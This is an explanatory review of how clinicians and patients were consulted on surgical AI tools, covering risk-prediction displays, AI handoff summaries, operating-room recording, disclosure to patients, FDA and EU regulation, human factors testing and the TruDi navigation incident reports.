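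Whether anyone can act on a prediction also depends on when it arrives and who sees it. For planned operations, surgeons and patients usually decide at a clinic visit two to four weeks ahead. A high score at that visit leaves time to adjust medication or postpone surgery. On the morning of the operation, the same score comes too late for most of that, although staff could still reserve an intensive care bed. Participants mostly imagined using the display before surgery, even though the project's name includes "real-time".

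Participants also wanted to ask "what-if" questions, such as how much the risk would fall if the patient quit smoking. A model that predicts complications can't necessarily answer these. Suppose smokers have a 12% risk of a complication and otherwise similar nonsmokers have 8%. If a surgeon changes "smoker" to "nonsmoker" on the screen, the model might show 8%. But many of those nonsmokers never smoked, and a patient who quits three weeks before surgery might still have a risk of 11%.

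With drugs, the answer could even be the opposite of the truth. Patients who take a drug for heart failure may have a high risk because of the heart failure. Removing the drug on the screen could then lower the predicted risk, even though actually stopping it could harm the patient. A reliable "what-if" feature needs evidence about what happens when people change treatment or habits, not just data on who had complications. Until the developers have that evidence, it would be safer to list factors that doctors already know how to treat and leave out the predicted reduction in risk.

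### The explanation surgeons asked for

Participants wanted to know which facts the model used, how much weight each had, and where the data came from. The weights may be of limited use, because they explain how the model reached its estimate but not whether the estimate is right. *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications*, which describes an earlier version of MySurgeryRisk, notes a debate over the value of such explanations. That version could calculate each factor's importance but didn't display it.

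Other requests would help doctors catch mistakes. One surgeon asked whether the model would still use a patient's cholesterol result if it was more than a year old, or give no score. Others pointed out that the hospital's records often contained outdated lists of drugs and diagnoses. If the display showed the date of each result and marked missing information, a doctor could see that a score was based on a drug the patient no longer took.

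One surgeon was willing to use the existing calculator as a "black box" because several papers had tested it and the results seemed to fit. This suggests that good validation might persuade some surgeons more than a detailed explanation would.

One focus group pointed out that the model learned only from patients who had surgery, so no display of its results could show what would have happened to them without it. A patient with a 10% risk of dying after an operation may have a much higher risk if nobody operates. Participants were comfortable with a risk estimate but thought it would be wrong for the software to recommend for or against surgery.

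The most commonly requested new feature was a personal record comparing predicted complications with those each doctor's patients actually had. This could be misleading for rare outcomes. A surgeon with 100 patients a year and an expected death rate of 2% would have about a one in seven chance of seeing no deaths, and about the same chance of seeing four or more, through luck alone. A record covering several surgeons or years would be fairer. If doctors prevented some of the predicted complications, the predictions would also look too high, as happens with warnings of low blood pressure.

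Some of the requests conflict. Participants found the display too dense for a busy clinic, but they also asked for more detail about each score and for new predictions, such as whether the patient would be able to go home. A short summary that opens into more detail might meet both needs, and participants liked being able to see the detail behind each score in the prototype. But they only watched a demonstration, which couldn't show whether they would get lost when using the display themselves. Davidson and colleagues plan to have doctors think aloud while using the next version, a method that exposed many usability problems in the control tower's software.

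Clinicians in *Integrating machine learning predictions for perioperative risk* asked for some of the same things. They suggested showing modifiable risks, ways to reduce them and reasons to trust the model. They also thought risk estimates could help when a patient moves from the operating room to intensive care. An intensive care nurse might want to know what to watch for overnight, while a surgeon might want to know whether to delay the operation. Because of differences like this, *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, recommends different explanations for each role.

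The Florida study included no nurses, patients or managers, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Their absence could matter for the next step. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (2026) describes a plan for high scores to trigger referrals automatically, for example to specialists in elderly care or nutrition. A score counts as high if it passes the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a rule called the Youden index. This rule doesn't account for how rare the complication is or what a referral costs. If sensitivity and specificity were both 80% and 2% of patients had the complication, only 16 of every 212 patients referred would go on to have it. The others might still benefit from better preparation, but the services receiving them should have a say in the threshold.

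### What approval in a survey leaves open

Surveys can reach more people than design studies, and they usually find that operating room staff approve of AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of nurses' attitudes | 1,197 participants in six studies | 86% expected AI and robots to reduce nurses' workload; 79% accepted AI in nursing |
| AI anxiety in two Turkish hospitals | 155 staff, including 37 operating room nurses | 65% thought AI could be used to keep patients safe; average anxiety was 3.2 out of 5 |
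| Neurosurgical teams | 33 people, then 100, of whom 11 were nurses | 85% agreed with live warnings of hazards; 49% agreed with AI managing follow-up |

The neurosurgical survey shows most clearly why approval of a tool doesn't specify its design. Layard Horsfall, Palmisciano and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes of the Surgical Team Toward Artificial Intelligence in Neurosurgery*, first asked open questions at one hospital and used the answers to write six scenarios. In one, software connected to the surgical microscope outlines a tumor, shows the safest route to it and gives an alert when the risk is high. The 85% who agreed with this scenario did not have to choose whether the alert should be a sound or a symbol, or say how many false alarms they would accept.

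Someone can support warnings in general and dislike a particular one, so that 85% doesn't show that a loud alarm would be welcome. The participants in the German headset study also liked the idea of their product, but they didn't want any warning tones during surgery. To design the warning, a developer also has to find out who should receive it, how that person can dismiss it with sterile gloves on, and what they are likely to be doing at the time.

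The survey is more useful for identifying where to ask more questions. Only 49% agreed with AI telephoning patients after surgery and booking their appointments, while 66% agreed with a robotic arm inserting screws into the spine by itself. Some respondents to the open questions worried about losing the human touch, which may explain the difference. But Layard Horsfall and colleagues recruited the 100 respondents largely through social media in 2020, and 60 of them were surgeons, so the percentages are poor evidence of what nurses thought then or think now.

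Respondents may also know little about the technology they are rating, as most of the Ontario nurses did when they judged the Operating Room Black Box. In *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety and Patient Safety Attitudes Among Operating Room Professionals*, by Ongun, Sahin Koze and Altinbas (2025), 70% of the staff didn't know how surgeons could use AI. Nearly all had heard of surgical robots, but only seven of the 155 had heard of decision support systems for surgery. Their answers therefore reflect their impression of AI in general more than their opinion of a risk display or an anatomical overlay.

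The anxiety scores are also hard to interpret. Staff who thought AI could improve safety scored higher on the anxiety scale, 3.4 compared with 3.0. Ongun and colleagues call this greater openness to change, although a higher score on the scale means more anxiety. Their results section also reports more anxiety among people who expected ethical problems, but the table of scores shows less. A hospital couldn't safely use these results to decide which staff to reassure or what to reassure them about.

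Ye and Huang (2025), in *Opinions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among operating room nurses*, combined studies to get a clearer answer, but the total of 1,197 participants makes the results look more precise than they are. More than half of the participants came from a study of how well healthcare professionals could spot aneurysms in surgical videos, and the tables contain no opinions from it. The 79% who accepted AI in nursing is a simple average of two other studies. In one, 60.5% of 43 pediatric nurses were willing to use AI, and in the other, 97.9% of 378 nurses of various kinds accepted it. Giving each nurse equal weight would raise the average to 94%, but most of these nurses might not work in an operating room.

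Ye and Huang also calculated odds ratios as if each study had surveyed two groups of 100 people. This method turns 80% approval into an odds ratio of 16 by dividing the odds of agreeing (80 to 20) by the odds of disagreeing (20 to 80). The odds ratio contains no more information than the original percentage, though it looks like a strong effect. They acknowledge that most of the studies were of poor quality and advise caution.

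### Nurses evaluate AI-written summaries

In 2026, surgeons at Children's Health in Dallas began using an AI tool that turns their notes into summaries for the intensive care nurses who receive patients after surgery. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports on a conference talk in which two nurse leaders, Lindsey Patto and Brennan Lewis, described how their team evaluated 117 summaries. The team compared AI-written and surgeon-written versions on nine qualities, including accuracy, organization and usefulness.

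The AI versions did better on seven of the nine qualities. They were more thorough and easier to understand, partly because they replaced surgeons' abbreviations with plain English. But they weren't always accurate or up to date, and those may be the two most important qualities for a nurse taking over a patient. A clear summary that lists yesterday's drug dose could be more dangerous than a cryptic note with the right one, since a nurse has less reason to question it. These results are therefore not enough to recommend the tool. The hospital would also need to know how often the summaries were wrong and whether nurses noticed the errors before acting on them.

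Patto also said that the AI versions took longer to read and that some passages made nurses stop and wonder whether the surgeon had meant them. A surgeon reviewing the same summary might not notice this, because surgeons already know what happened in the operation. The nurses' comments point to changes that an attitude survey wouldn't have suggested, such as showing when each piece of information was last updated or linking a doubtful sentence to the surgeon's original words. The nurses are now working with the surgeons to improve the tool. They haven't tested whether it makes patients safer, which would require counting missed treatments or other handover errors with and without it.

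## What patients asked for: risk prediction and recording during surgery

Patients under general anesthesia cannot turn off an overlay as a surgeon can, or complain about an alarm as a nurse can, and they may never learn that software influenced the operation. But beforehand, patients can help decide what a system is for, who may use the data, what staff tell patients about it, which risks are worth taking and which results count as success.

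Patients can make some of these choices themselves at a clinic visit before surgery, where they can refuse a recording or explain which complication they would find hardest to live with. But developers and researchers make other choices months or years earlier, so a patient who thinks a trial is measuring the wrong outcome can decline to join but can't change what it measures.

### Consent, consultation and shared design

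People use "patient involvement" to mean at least three things. Consent lets patients accept or refuse something in their own care. In consultation, researchers ask patients for their opinions and decide what to do with the answers. In shared design, patients help make decisions about the system, such as when an alert appears or what a trial measures.

*The OR black box in urology* (Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% of 316 patients at a hospital in Kiel, Germany, "consented" to the storage of video from their operations. But the patients were only being consulted for their opinion, since the questionnaires were anonymous and nobody could have used an answer as permission to store a particular patient's video.

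The word "co-design" can mislead in a similar way. Davidson and colleagues call their meetings about the MySurgeryRisk display "co-design sessions." The doctors who attended may well have shared in the design, but no one else took part, including the patients whose risks the display shows.

Consultation doesn't guarantee consent either. The Anesthesiology Control Tower's researchers surveyed the public but monitored their patients under a waiver of consent.

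### A prediction that arrives while the patient is asleep

After removing a diseased piece of bowel, a surgeon can join the two ends, but the join may leak and cause a serious infection. The alternative is a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perspectives on AI-based decision support in surgery*, asked 19 people who had had bowel surgery about software that would predict, during the operation, whether the join will leak. They held four focus groups and seven interviews.

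Participants liked the idea as long as the software only advised. They wanted the surgeon to make the decision, be able to override the prediction and document the decision openly. They also wanted surgeons to consider quality of life and tailor their explanations to each patient.

Quality of life matters here because the right choice depends on how bad the patient considers each outcome, as well as on the predicted risk. Suppose the software estimates a 10% risk of a leak, and that a stoma would avoid the leak entirely. A patient who considers a leak five times as bad as living with a stoma should prefer to have the bowel joined, because the stoma is the better choice only when the risk exceeds 20% (1/5). For a patient who considers a leak 20 times as bad, the threshold is 5% (1/20), so that patient should prefer the stoma. The surgeon can't ask the patient once the estimate appears during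 surgery, so they have to discuss this beforehand, and the surgeon has to remember the answer or write it down.

The same problem affects how researchers judge the software. If a trial counted only leaks, a program that recommended a stoma for everyone would look perfect. Patients could point this out before a trial begins and ask researchers to count unnecessary stomas too. Ben Hmido and colleagues asked for views on such software in general, so their study doesn't show whether any developer has done this.

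According to Digestive Cancers Europe's *Understanding AI in Colorectal Surgery* (2025), four patient organizations helped with the study. One was a Dutch association for people with stomas, so some participants probably knew from experience what the choice involves. But members of patient organizations may be better informed, and more used to discussing their treatment, than most people facing the operation.

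The right to override protects patients only if the surgeon uses it well. A surgeon can defer to a wrong prediction or dismiss a correct one, and the patient won't see either. The request for documentation is important because a record of the prediction, the decision and the reason would let a patient ask about the decision afterwards and let the hospital check how often overriding the software helped.

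### Patients and surgeons worry about different things

*Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* compares interviews with patients, caregivers and neurosurgeons. Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain cancer, and a machine learning model would help predict the patient's prognosis and inform decisions about surgery. The table gives the number of interviews in which each topic came up.

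| Subject | Patients (13) | Caregivers (14) | Neurosurgeons (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could guide the neurosurgeon | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| The model could guide the patient's decision | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The model is experimental | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The output may be inaccurate or may not apply | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Neurosurgeons may rely on it too much | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Patients and caregivers worried about being among the first people treated with the model's help, while surgeons worried about whether its output would be right. This difference is suggestive, but the groups are small and people may have concerns they didn't mention. A high accuracy score might reassure a surgeon but not a patient who wants to know how many people have already had surgery with the model's help.

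Some patients also want to decide whether AI is used in their care. *Patients' Views on AI for Risk Prediction in Shared Decision-Making* reports interviews with 20 people who had had a knee replaced, 11 of whom had suffered a substantial complication. Participants thought personal risk estimates could give them realistic expectations and something concrete to discuss with the surgeon. They also saw choosing whether to use AI as part of their right to make decisions about their care. That choice is easy to respect when a surgeon consults a risk calculator in a clinic, but harder when the software is built into the equipment and runs during every operation.

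### How views of AI surgery have developed

An earlier study found the same preference for a human in charge. In *Attitudes of patients and their relatives toward artificial intelligence in neurosurgery*, Palmisciano, Jamjoom and colleagues questioned a focus group of former patients and used the five themes that emerged to write a survey based on imaginary cases, which they gave to hospital patients and their relatives. According to Layard Horsfall and colleagues, who later adapted the method for surgical staff, respondents approved of AI that supported the neurosurgeon, but most disagreed with a machine operating entirely on its own. Respondents were comfortable with partly autonomous surgery in general and less comfortable when they imagined being the patient.

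A developer who asks people whether a technology is acceptable may therefore get a more favorable answer than one who asks whether they would have it used on themselves tomorrow.

Between March 2024 and March 2025, Risch and colleagues asked people who were about to have surgery how confident they were in AI assistance during the operation. About 55% were confident in it for the whole operation, 64% for simple steps and 54% for complex steps. Older patients were more confident. On a scale from 1 (very confident) to 5 (very uncertain), the average was 2.1 among patients aged 75 or over and 2.9 among those under 60. Risch and colleagues suggest that older patients may trust their surgical team more or be more willing to accept a technology that doctors endorse. If so, they are mainly trusting the doctors, who then have more responsibility to know whether the software works.

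Risch and colleagues conclude that patients broadly accept AI-assisted surgery when there are transparent rules, but 55% is a small majority to call broad acceptance. They also asked everyone the same questions without varying the rules, so they can't show that better rules would make patients more willing. Patients who agreed with the survey's other statements tended to be more confident in AI, but the researchers acknowledge that both could reflect a general openness to technology.

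### Why patients want the recording

*Patient Perceptions of Audio and Video Recording in the Operating Room* (Gallant, Brelsford and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed interviews about recording. In August 2018, the researchers spoke to 49 people at their appointments before planned surgery at a highly specialized hospital and asked about a hypothetical system that would record sound and video continuously. One of the researchers, Grantcharov, invented the Operating Room Black Box.

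Patients thought recordings could make surgery safer and improve training. Some imagined that recording would discourage bad behavior by the team, while others feared it would make the surgeons and nurses anxious, which a patient might reasonably dislike more than being filmed.

Patients also wanted an objective record of their operation, to help with future care, to use as evidence in a dispute, or out of curiosity. According to the review *Computer vision in surgery*, 88% felt that if anyone owned the video, it was the patient, not the hospital or surgeon. They thought a recording could legally protect both the surgeon and the patient.

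These wishes conflict with the protections that made the Black Box acceptable to staff. Deleting recordings within 30 days reassures nurses, but it would leave a patient who needs another operation in five years with nothing to show the next surgeon. A patient with a serious complication might still be too ill to ask for the recording before it is deleted. In Ottawa, the researchers arranged for the hospital's health records and patient advocacy departments to answer requests for recordings, but patients also have to know about the deadline.

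In Kiel, 59% of patients agreed with having access only to the video from inside the body, which doesn't show the staff. But 83% wanted access to documentation of complications, the material most likely to lead to a complaint, so providing the video alone may not be a good compromise.

### Support with conditions

The French survey *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* shows how far patients and staff disagree about the legal use of recordings. Of the 132 patients, 85% supported recording, and 77% thought it would make professionals more accountable. Among patients who had suffered complications, 70% favored using recordings as legal evidence, compared with 47% of the others. More than three quarters of the staff feared that recordings would be used against them, and more than half said they would feel mistrustful working in a room with the system.

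Patients and staff understand the issue well enough but want different things, so a hospital can't satisfy both by explaining the system better. It has to decide what happens when an injured patient asks for the recording, and then tell both groups the same thing.

About 36% of the French patients had experienced a surgical or anesthetic complication, which gave them reason to care about accountability. The researchers had also recruited the patients through patient associations, so their support for recording may differ from that of patients in general. Only 11% thought recording would reduce their anxiety, and 20% thought it would make them more satisfied with their care. Two thirds were concerned about privacy.

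Support was higher in Kiel, where 304 of 316 patients agreed to video storage, including all 181 with cancer. Among those without cancer, about 91% agreed. Risch and colleagues also cite a Danish study in which 98% of 306 patients accepted the Black Box. But in Kiel the surgeon handed out the questionnaire while obtaining consent for the operation, and even with anonymous forms, patients may not have wanted to seem difficult just before that surgeon operated on them.

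The patients in Kiel agreed with nearly everything they were asked about:

| Statement about recordings | Patients who agreed |
|---|---|
| Doctors may use them for medical documentation | 96% |
| Patients should first receive spoken and written information | 95% |
| Scientific value is enough, without personal benefit | 90% |
| The hospital should remove identities before passing them on | 85% |
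| Patients should have independent access to the video | 82% |
| Patients should be paid if the hospital passes on their data | 51% |

Such high figures make it hard to tell which conditions patients would insist on. Researchers would learn more from questions that force a choice, such as whether patients would still agree if the hospital deleted the video after 30 days or if a company analyzed it. Who receives the data seems to matter a lot. Risch and colleagues cite a British survey of 408 patients in which 78% would share health data with the National Health Service but only 26% with commercial companies. A leaflet that mentions safety research but not the company analyzing the recordings would omit something many patients care about.

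Only 12 patients in Kiel refused. They were on average 13 years younger than those who agreed, none had cancer, and they had much less confidence in AI. The researchers didn't ask why they refused, though their answers would probably have been more useful for improving the hospital's plans than those of additional patients who agreed.

In a French survey, 86% of patients called for a formal consent process for everyone recorded, which is stricter than Ottawa's opt-out rule for some observational studies. But the survey didn't describe an arrangement like Ottawa's, which some of these patients might have accepted. It is also unclear how many patients in Ottawa read the notices about recording.

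### What patients changed in Ottawa

The Ottawa work also comes closest to shared design with patients. *Bringing the patient voice into the operating room* describes how the researchers involved two patient advisors, Maxime Lê and Laurie Proulx, who co-wrote the paper. The hospital's patient and family council put the researchers in touch with candidates. The researchers interviewed several and recruited two so that neither would be a token patient among professionals. Both had had several operations. The researchers paid them in the first year and worked out their roles with them.

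The interviews with patients before installation produced 82 themes. The researchers cut these to 34, and Boet and colleagues report that the advisors then chose the ten that patients most needed to hear about. The advisors and the team also decided when to tell patients. The advisors suggested the assessment visit several weeks before surgery, because patients would have time to ask questions and wouldn't have another worry on the day of surgery.

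A surgeon or engineer might not have thought to make this decision. The team says it helped persuade many patients to be recorded, but gives no figure and had no comparison group.

The advisors described differences in how staff had treated them while they were awake, before or during surgery. In response, the team planned studies of whether staff explain what is happening, what comes next and what choices the patient has. The recordings could show how often staff do this and whether training improves it. The team also intended to work with patients to choose outcomes for later studies.

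But the advisors didn't change what the cameras captured or how the algorithms analyzed it, and the paper doesn't report a completed study with an outcome they had chosen. The published accounts of the other systems also contain no clear example of patients changing a specific software feature or outcome measure. The GoNoGoNet focus groups took place after the model was built, and the control tower's researchers don't specify what their public survey changed.

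Two advisors can't represent all surgical patients, and the researchers chose the pair they thought fitted best with the team. They evaluated the collaboration by surveying the two advisors and four researchers, all of whom were pleased with it. A more demanding test would be to list the advisors' suggestions, including those the team rejected, and explain what happened to each. If a team rejects every suggestion that would cost money or delay the project, it is closer to consulting patients than to sharing the design work with them.

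### Should surgeons tell every patient about AI?

In *AI in the OR*, Congdon (2026) argues that patients deserve to be fully informed about how AI is used to plan and perform their surgery. Congdon quotes Ehsan Jazini, a spine surgeon in Virginia who shows patients examples of robotic surgery, discusses the benefits and risks, and leaves the decision to them.

The best reason to tell every patient about the AI is that a patient who hears nothing beforehand loses the only chance to ask a question or refuse. Doctors also can't always guess what matters to a patient. A surgeon might consider an overlay trivial, while a patient might object to being one of the first people it is used on or to a company keeping the video. Secrecy can also damage trust. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for an experiment on attitudes to AI in facial surgery, cites experimental evidence that patients react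 badly when nobody discloses the use of AI, and surveys in which people trusted AI least in surgery.

The opposing view is that a surgeon should discuss AI when it changes the patient's risk or options. A consent conversation is supposed to help someone make a decision, and a worried patient can take in only so much. Someone who hears about a dozen programs may miss the one that affects the operation. It is also odd to single out AI if an older program or a new instrument carries more risk and nobody mentions it. And if patients can't refuse a tool, telling them about it may feel like a formality.

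The weakness of the narrower rule is that someone has to judge whether the risk has changed. The people who judge this have often bought the system or helped develop it. For a new tool, they may also have no evidence either way.

Surgeons have reason to discuss a dissection overlay such as GoNoGoNet with patients, because it is meant to influence where they cut and its green areas can be wrong. No study has shown that overlays change the rate of bile duct injuries, but that doesn't establish that the risk is the same. Lia and colleagues also note that few such tools have got past pilot testing, which is what worried the glioblastoma patients.

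Under both rules, therefore, the surgeon should mention the overlay. The surgeon could explain in a minute that colored areas will appear on the screen, that they may be wrong, that nobody has yet shown they prevent injuries, and that the operation can go ahead without them. If the surgeon never sees the software's output, it can't affect the dissection, and the patient mainly needs to know who gets the video and why.

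Hospitals seem to have little reason to tell patients about AI used for scheduling. *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management* reviews 22 studies, 16 of which are mainly about predicting how long an operation will take. If the prediction moves an operation from 10:00 to 10:30, a separate conversation about the software would waste time. The patient also couldn't easily opt out, because the hospital has to fit everyone into one schedule.

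But errors in scheduling can affect care. Suppose a room is open for 480 minutes and the software predicts 150 minutes for each of three operations, or 450 in total. If it underestimates each by 15 minutes, they will need 495, and the hospital may cancel the last one. If it makes this mistake more often for patients with complicated conditions, those patients and the ones scheduled after them will wait longer. Two of the 22 studies tried to predict cancellations. A hospital could use these predictions to decide which patients to phone with an offer of help, or which to give less convenient slots. The second use changes a patient's access to surgery, so the narrower rule should require disclosure.

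People are also wary of administrative software. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* (2024) reports a survey of 1,488 US adults from late 2021. About 56% were comfortable with a model that predicts stroke in an emergency, but only 37% with one that predicts missed appointments and 22% with one that predicts whether patients will pay their bills. People who had experienced discrimination in health care had about half the odds of being comfortable with both administrative models. The survey didn't ask about models that predict how long operations will take, which may bother people less.

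A sensible policy would be for a hospital to publish a plain-language list of all its AI tools and reserve individual conversations for those that can affect the operation, the patient's access to it or the use of identifiable data. Tools with unknown effects on the operation should count as affecting it. In the US survey, people who found their health system's privacy policies clear were more comfortable with both kinds of model, though this doesn't prove that clearer policies would make others more comfortable. Patients could help write the list and, more importantly, challenge the hospital's decisions about which tools are too minor to discuss.

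## What laws and workplace agreements require

Researchers or hospital leaders chose to do most of the consultation in the earlier cases, and the law requires less. A company selling operating room software often has to show that its intended users can operate the software safely, and European hospitals will have to tell staff before starting to use certain AI systems. Neither duty gives nurses or surgeons the power to reject a product. Staff who have that power usually get it from employment law or a contract.

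### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device mainly by its intended use. Software counts if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, for example. In 2016, Congress excluded administrative software and some decision support. Decision support has to meet four conditions to qualify for the exclusion:

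- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about care.
- It lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them.

GoNoGoNet analyzes video and the Hypotension Prediction Index analyzes a pressure wave, so neither meets the first condition. Scheduling software is normally administrative. A risk display such as MySurgeryRisk is harder to classify because it mainly uses hospital records. Its status could depend partly on whether doctors can check the reasons for a score, as the surgeons in Florida asked to do.

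The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. Unlike US law, it doesn't exclude decision support that a doctor can check, so the same risk calculator could be a device in Germany but not in the United States. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organization, called a notified body, must assess software in all three classes before the company can sell it.

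Both systems depend on intended use, so two programs that analyze the same recording can differ in legal status. A program that uses the recording to predict a patient's complications is probably a medical device, while one that counts how often the door opens, so that managers can improve routines, probably is not.

The FDA doesn't require companies to test most AI medical devices on patients, according to a Reuters investigation that Tuoi Tre News republished as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Human factors testing, which checks whether people can use a device safely, may therefore be the main chance for nurses and surgeons outside the company to try a product before it goes on sale.

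### Human factors testing, step by step

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes a process for designing devices around the people who use them. The guidance is nonbinding, so a company may use another method that satisfies the law.

The company first identifies the users, the places where they will work and everything they will handle, including cables and instructions. The surgeon reads the overlay, but a circulating nurse may start the system and switch the display, and an engineer may maintain it. The unconscious patient isn't a user, so patients have no role in this kind of testing.

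The company then lists the critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake could cause serious harm. These would include noticing that the overlay has frozen and understanding that uncolored tissue isn't necessarily safe, but might not include adjusting the brightness.

Next, the company tests early designs with small groups and fixes the problems that appear. The control tower's think-aloud sessions and seven software revisions followed this step. Changing the design is better than adding a warning or more training. For example, if nurses keep plugging a cable into the wrong socket, a plug that fits only the right socket will prevent more errors than a sentence in the manual.

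Finally, the company validates the finished design. Representative users attempt the critical tasks in realistic conditions, with the training real users would get and without help from the researchers. Observers record errors and close calls, then ask the participants what happened. Instead of applying a pass mark, the company has to examine each serious error and judge whether another design change would reduce the risk.

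According to the consultancy RegDesk, the FDA advises companies to include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if their differences could affect how they use the device. If surgeons, circulating nurses and engineers are three such groups, the overlay needs at least 45 participants. Developers should check the latest version of the guidance for the current figure and consult the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), which uses the device's risk to determine what information a company should submit.

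A test with 15 people will usually reveal a common problem but can easily miss a rare one. If 20% of nurses would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 makes it is about 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵). If only 5% would make it, the chance falls to 54%. Even if all 15 succeed, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. The test also doesn't measure whether the nurses want the product.

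The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, taking account of users' training and working conditions. It doesn't specify a number of participants.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. Most software that advises surgeons would qualify.

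Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. This is useful for a display with green zones, but Article 14 sets no test of whether surgeons rely on the zones too much.

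Hospitals also have a duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In an operating room, a circulating nurse who can reach the off switch but feels unable to use it without the surgeon's permission may not have enough authority.

The same article requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be "subject to" a high-risk system before using it at work. That phrase clearly covers someone whom the software evaluates. It is less clear whether it covers a scrub nurse who works beside a screen showing the patient's anatomy, so a cautious hospital would tell the whole team.

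Software that monitors and evaluates employees' performance can be high-risk even if it isn't a medical device, because the Act lists that use separately. A recorder that scores how well staff follow a checklist might therefore count as high-risk, depending on what its maker intends and whether it evaluates individuals.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for separately listed uses, such as evaluating employees, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules for devices may change again before then, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to leave most of these requirements to medical device law instead of applying the Act to devices directly.

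A nurse could take part in a company's validation test and receive notice from the hospital but have no say in whether the hospital uses the product. The test lets the company learn from the nurse's mistakes, and the notice lets the nurse prepare or object. To have a say, the nurse or a representative has to take part in the decision, and someone has to be obliged to consider their view.

### How staff and companies report harm

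The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who has to report problems once a device is on sale in the United States:

| Who reports | What happened | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
| Hospital | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
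| Hospital | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A malfunction that harmed nobody | FDA, if the hospital chooses | None |

The last row matters most for software that advises people. Suppose an overlay mistakenly colors the main bile duct green and the surgeon notices in time. The hospital doesn't have to report the malfunction, although the next surgeon may not notice it. A manufacturer that learns of the malfunction must report it if a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury.

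Staff can therefore start the process by complaining to the company, even orally, and the company must then evaluate whether the event is reportable. The nurses who asked for a company representative at their first cases with GoNoGoNet wanted practical help, but a representative would also hear about errors that might otherwise go unrecorded.

Hospitals can also report near misses to independent safety organizations. In August 2026, the American patient safety organization ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

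In the EU, manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died or there is a serious threat to public health. National authorities must encourage health professionals and patients to report incidents too.

### The TruDi sinus-surgery reports

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, its seller Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to the system. According to the company, the AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

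In about three years without AI, the system was the subject of seven reports to the FDA of malfunctions and one of an injury, according to Reuters. After AI was added, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain, and two had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

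Both stroke patients sued, alleging that the AI had contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the injuries.

The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it can't establish that the AI caused harm. Reports rose from an average of fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly nine times as many. If surgeons had also used the system nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using its reports to measure rates or changes over time, because many events go unreported, some reports are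 inaccurate, and the agency doesn't know how often people use each device. Several reports may also describe the same event.

The reported errors aren't obviously connected to the AI, either. Tracking an instrument's position is a different function from planning a path through the anatomy. A recall in September 2023 shows that other software faults could produce similar errors. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) reports that one software version could display the tip of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong place. It attributes this to a "software design change" and doesn't mention AI, but this doesn't rule out AI as a cause of other events.

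To settle the question, investigators would need the number of operations performed with each software version and logs showing whether the AI was running and what it displayed. They could then compare injury rates and reconstruct individual operations. Hospitals could ask for access to these logs before buying a product.

One of the lawsuits also alleges that the surgeon who performed both operations, a paid consultant to Acclarent, had warned the company about unresolved problems before it added the AI. The suit further alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't establish whether the surgeon gave the warning. If the surgeon did, the company consulted an expert user but was free to ignore the warning.

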